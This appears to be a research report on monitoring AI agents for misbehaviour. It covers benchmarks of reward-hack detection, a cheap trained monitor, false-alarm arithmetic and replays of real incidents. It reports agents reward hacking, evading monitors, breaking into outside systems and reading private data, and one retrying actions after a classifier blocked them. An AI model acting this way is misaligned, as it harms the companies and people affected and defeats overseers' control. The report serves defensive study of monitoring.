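Claude Opus 5 had the best results, but every model missed some hacks. HackBench gives no credit to a monitor that correctly suspects a session but names the wrong command, so its figures are not comparable with Hall and Thompson's. All 169 transcripts contain a hack, so HackBench also does not measure false alarms in honest sessions.

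Only 41 of the transcripts contain natural hacks, and the other 128 are synthetic. To make these, GLM-5.2 inserted hacking commands into honest runs and changed later outputs to match, and two other models checked the results. Li and colleagues used synthetic cases because the agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and the hacks that did occur were of only a few types.

Even the natural cases may favor some monitors. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol screen the transcripts in eight parts to find candidates, which people then checked. A natural hack that GPT-5.6 Sol can't recognize would not have entered the benchmark, so the model's recall on natural hacks is probably lower than its score suggests.

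### False alarms from models used off the shelf

Recent models can differ widely in how often they raise false alarms, even with the same monitoring instructions. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, mostly inexpensive ones, with the same instructions on about 5,000 examples from six public collections. A score above 50 out of 100 counted as a flag. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2% of the innocent examples, while GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. GPT-5 Nano generally gave higher scores, so a higher threshold would remove some of its false alarms, but a company would first need labeled examples to discover the problem.

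The models did worse on the material that most resembles real agent work. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long sessions with tools, including MALT, than on the other sources. The share of reward hacking they caught was about 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues can't attribute the drop to length alone, because the tasks and the types of cheating also differed. They left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, so the test doesn't cover sessions that run to millions of tokens.

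Training can help a small model detect reward hacking. When Quan and colleagues trained one and tested it on a collection left out of the training data, its performance improved for five of the six collections.

### Small monitors trained for the task

Cost is one of the main reasons a company might not monitor everything. *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026) reports that OpenAI estimates its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the agents it covers. An incidental tool adds almost no cost because the company already pays for its main job.

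Ferrao and Kumar developed a much cheaper monitor called Gleipnir. A typical AI monitor writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, which takes most of the computing. Gleipnir skips this step. They trained it as follows:

1. A large model, Kimi K3, read 8,688 agent transcripts with a detailed description of harmful behavior, and gave each transcript a probability of being harmful.
2. Ferrao and Kumar discarded the transcripts on which Kimi K3 disagreed with the known answer, which left 7,836.
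3. They trained smaller models to reproduce Kimi K3's probabilities.

When Gleipnir reads a new transcript, it produces a raw score z₁ for the answer "harmful" and z₀ for "benign", then converts them into a probability:

probability of harm = e^(z₁) ÷ (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁))

The company can choose a probability threshold and flag any transcript that scores above it. An ordinary code review doesn't produce such a score, so the company would have to rewrite the reviewer's instructions to make it flag agents slightly more or less readily.

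The larger version of Gleipnir scored 0.951 on six benchmarks not used in training, about the same as the best monitor that writes out its reasoning (0.942), and cost 229 times less. A perfect monitor would score 1 on this measure, which considers only false-positive rates up to 20%. At the researchers' rental price for a processor, scoring 1,000 transcripts of about 12,400 tokens each, the average length in their speed test, would cost about 54 cents. That figure assumes the processor is always busy, so a company with few sessions would pay more for each. The smaller version took about a twentieth of a second to score a typical transcript.

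Gleipnir is weak at detecting misbehavior unlike its training examples. In those examples, as in the six benchmarks, agents that attack have a secret harmful task alongside their ordinary work. On attacks designed to evade monitors, Gleipnir did far worse than the strongest model tested, and it missed most cases of reward hacking by other agents. Ferrao and Kumar therefore recommend it as a first line of defense rather than the only one. A high score on one kind of misbehavior is poor evidence of how well a monitor detects another kind, and catching one spectacular case is poor evidence of how well an incidental tool would detect other kinds.

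A purpose-built monitor also gives a company some control over how independent the monitor is from the agent it watches. Gleipnir runs on openly available Qwen models, so a company can use it to watch agents from other developers. It also never reads the agents' private reasoning, which has led other monitors to accept harmful actions. But a company can lose this advantage, for example by having one Claude model watch another. A code reviewer or summarizer usually comes with its model already chosen, and that model may be the same one that runs the agent.

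### How rare misbehavior changes the comparison

Suppose a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate reads 10,000 sessions, and agents misbehaved in 2% of them, roughly the rate of severe monitor evasion in the SWE-chat sessions. The monitor catches 160 of the 200 sessions with misbehavior and falsely flags 490 of the other 9,800.

Some incidental tools raise fewer flags, such as a summarizer that occasionally mentions something odd. Nobody has measured their rates, so the ones used here are invented. A tool with 20% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate would catch 40 real cases and raise 49 false alarms.

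| Tool and rate of misbehavior | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, 2% of sessions | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Incidental tool, 2% of sessions | 40 | 49 | 45% |
| Monitor, 1 session in 10,000 | 0.8 | 500 | 0.16% |

If checking a flag takes ten minutes, the monitor's 650 flags take about 108 hours to review and the incidental tool's 89 take about 15. The incidental tool requires less review time per real case found, but it misses 160 cases, compared with the monitor's 40. Which is better depends on whether missed cases or reviewers who stop reading flags are the greater risk to the company.

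In the last row, the monitor has an 80% chance of flagging the one real case, but a reviewer would have to find it among about 500 false alarms. For half of the flags to be real, the monitor could raise only one false alarm for every 12,500 innocent sessions:

required false-positive rate = recall × base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) = 0.8 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.9999 ≈ 0.008%

METR says monitors still have considerable room for improvement where a company can accept only very few false alarms. Results at a 5% false-positive rate don't show what a monitor's recall would be at that stricter threshold.

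The opposite happens where misbehavior is common. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Marathon*, used a language model to review 1,300 attempts at very long programming tasks and found that agents had tried to cheat in 13.8% of them. At that rate, about 72% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. A developer could therefore be satisfied with a monitor in testing and find it unusable on everyday sessions, even if its error rates were the same in both.

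The incidental tool also looks less useful when the company already has the monitor. If the two tools' errors are independent, the incidental tool catches 20% of the 40 cases the monitor missed, or eight, and adds about 47 false alarms in sessions the monitor did not flag. About 15% of these new flags are real, compared with 45% when the incidental tool is used alone. If the two tools tend to miss the same cases, the share is even lower. The company might do better to lower the monitor's threshold slightly, unless the incidental tool covers sessions the monitor doesn't cover.

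### Retrospective tests on real incidents

Developers can also run a monitor on transcripts of a past incident to see whether it would have raised an alarm. These tests involve natural misbehavior, but the developer already knows what happened and is usually testing its own product.

OpenAI tested auto-review, the system that approves or blocks certain actions by its coding agents, on some of the evaluation runs in the Hugging Face attack. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Ferrao and Kumar also report that OpenAI's monitors for agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Neither system was running on those evaluations at the time.

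Hugging Face's log analyzer could hardly have caught the attack that early, because it had no access to the transcripts and messages in which the agents planned it. But the analyzer contributed more to stopping the attack than OpenAI's monitors did, because those monitors were not switched on.

Anthropic ran similar tests on three of the incidents in which its models had broken into real systems, and reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch such behavior. These monitors check for attempts to escape a test environment or use unexpected internet access. If they detect one, they block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic built them after the incidents to prevent similar ones, so the result suggests they would catch a repeat but is weak evidence of how well they would catch new kinds of misbehavior.

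Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous hacking requests would have blocked all three incidents, but they would also have blocked the intended exercise, because they didn't distinguish an attack on a real company from a legitimate exercise. They triggered on the instructions, which described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic tested them on the agents' actions alone, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the agent reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers in hacking evaluations because they would block legitimate exercises, so they could not have prevented these incidents in practice.

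The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode was more selective and would have blocked most of the actions in two of the three incidents. A replay doesn't show how an agent would respond to being stopped, so Anthropic restarted some runs from the point of the block. Claude Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different version of the same action, and the classifier blocked that too. Claude Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. After three blocks in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do, which would probably have brought a person into the session. Anthropic ran only a few of these experiments, and a more persistent agent might find a way around the block.

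Some code reviewers can also stop an agent by blocking a merge. Because a reviewer reads a change after the agent has finished the work, it can keep bad code out of a product but can't prevent the agent from stealing a password or deleting a database. A summarizer usually reads the record even later.

Fast alerts are useful only if staff also respond quickly. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, and it pages someone immediately for the most severe alerts. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of these severe alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the relevant work. In July, responders took more than five hours to begin stopping the evaluation runs. The new rule is practical only if false severe alerts are rare. A monitor that raised one in 5% of runs with no misbehavior would constantly interrupt research, and staff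 would soon be under pressure to dismiss its warnings.

### Transcripts that no monitor read

In these incidents, limited coverage caused more trouble than monitors failing to flag misbehavior in the transcripts they reviewed. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring had largely not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

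Anthropic's first search for past incidents also missed the fourth one. To publish quickly, the company relied on AI agents to gather roughly 141,000 transcripts, and the agents overlooked the set that contained it. In that incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It then broke into an outside system and read one person's private information. The incident went unnoticed for about seven months and came to light because people were preparing files for METR, not because a monitor raised an alarm.

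The wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents as severe as these four, which involved only seven runs in all. With a base rate this low, even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms. A monitor with a 5% false-positive rate would have flagged about 24 million of the transcripts. Even at a rate of 0.1%, checking only the 9.2 million transcripts in which a simple first scan had found signs of internet access would have left people with about 9,200 false alarms. The first scan made the search possible, but it could work only because these incidents all involved internet access. It would miss an agent that quietly sabotaged its own company's code without using the internet.

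Incidental tools may fill some of these gaps, because companies choose where to use them for reasons other than monitoring. A code reviewer reads changes from teams that aren't connected to a monitor, and a log analyzer covers servers whose owners may not know an agent can reach them. But none of the four incidents involved a pull request that a code reviewer at Anthropic would have read, and only the affected companies could have caught the intrusions in their logs.

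### What companies report about their monitors

The published results for purpose-built monitors are also incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI test their offline monitors with planted attacks, but GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge the monitors' overall effectiveness from what the two companies publish. GovAI knew of no other companies that had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

Anthropic's figures cover only the first stage, and the later stages could greatly reduce the share of attacks that lead to action. In a hypothetical case where a monitor flags 90% of the planted attacks, the filters keep 70% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what reaches them, only about half of the attacks (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 50%) lead to any action. Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, which left the tasks in use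 too long.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is not very informative if employees notice only the obvious cases. For example, if employees notice 10 blatant cases and miss 90 subtle ones, a monitor could flag the same 10, miss the same 90 and still score perfectly on this test.

GovAI asks companies for fuller figures and for planted attacks that resemble real ones, since detection rates mean little if the attacks are unrealistic. Realistic examples are hard to get. For both HackBench and MALT, natural cases were scarce, and researchers had to create most of the examples themselves.

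Control research has begun to test monitors against agents that try to hide what they are doing. In early work, METR found that more capable monitors caught more of these agents, and that more capable agents evaded detection more often. UK AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* describes some outside testing, in which government researchers look for weaknesses in AI companies' internal monitors.

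A company could test a summarizer on the same transcripts of planted misbehavior that it uses to test its monitor. To test a code reviewer or a log analyzer, it would have to build a matching code change or set of log entries for each case. It would also have to run the tools on innocent sessions, because a summarizer that mentions every odd command would have excellent recall but be useless to its readers.
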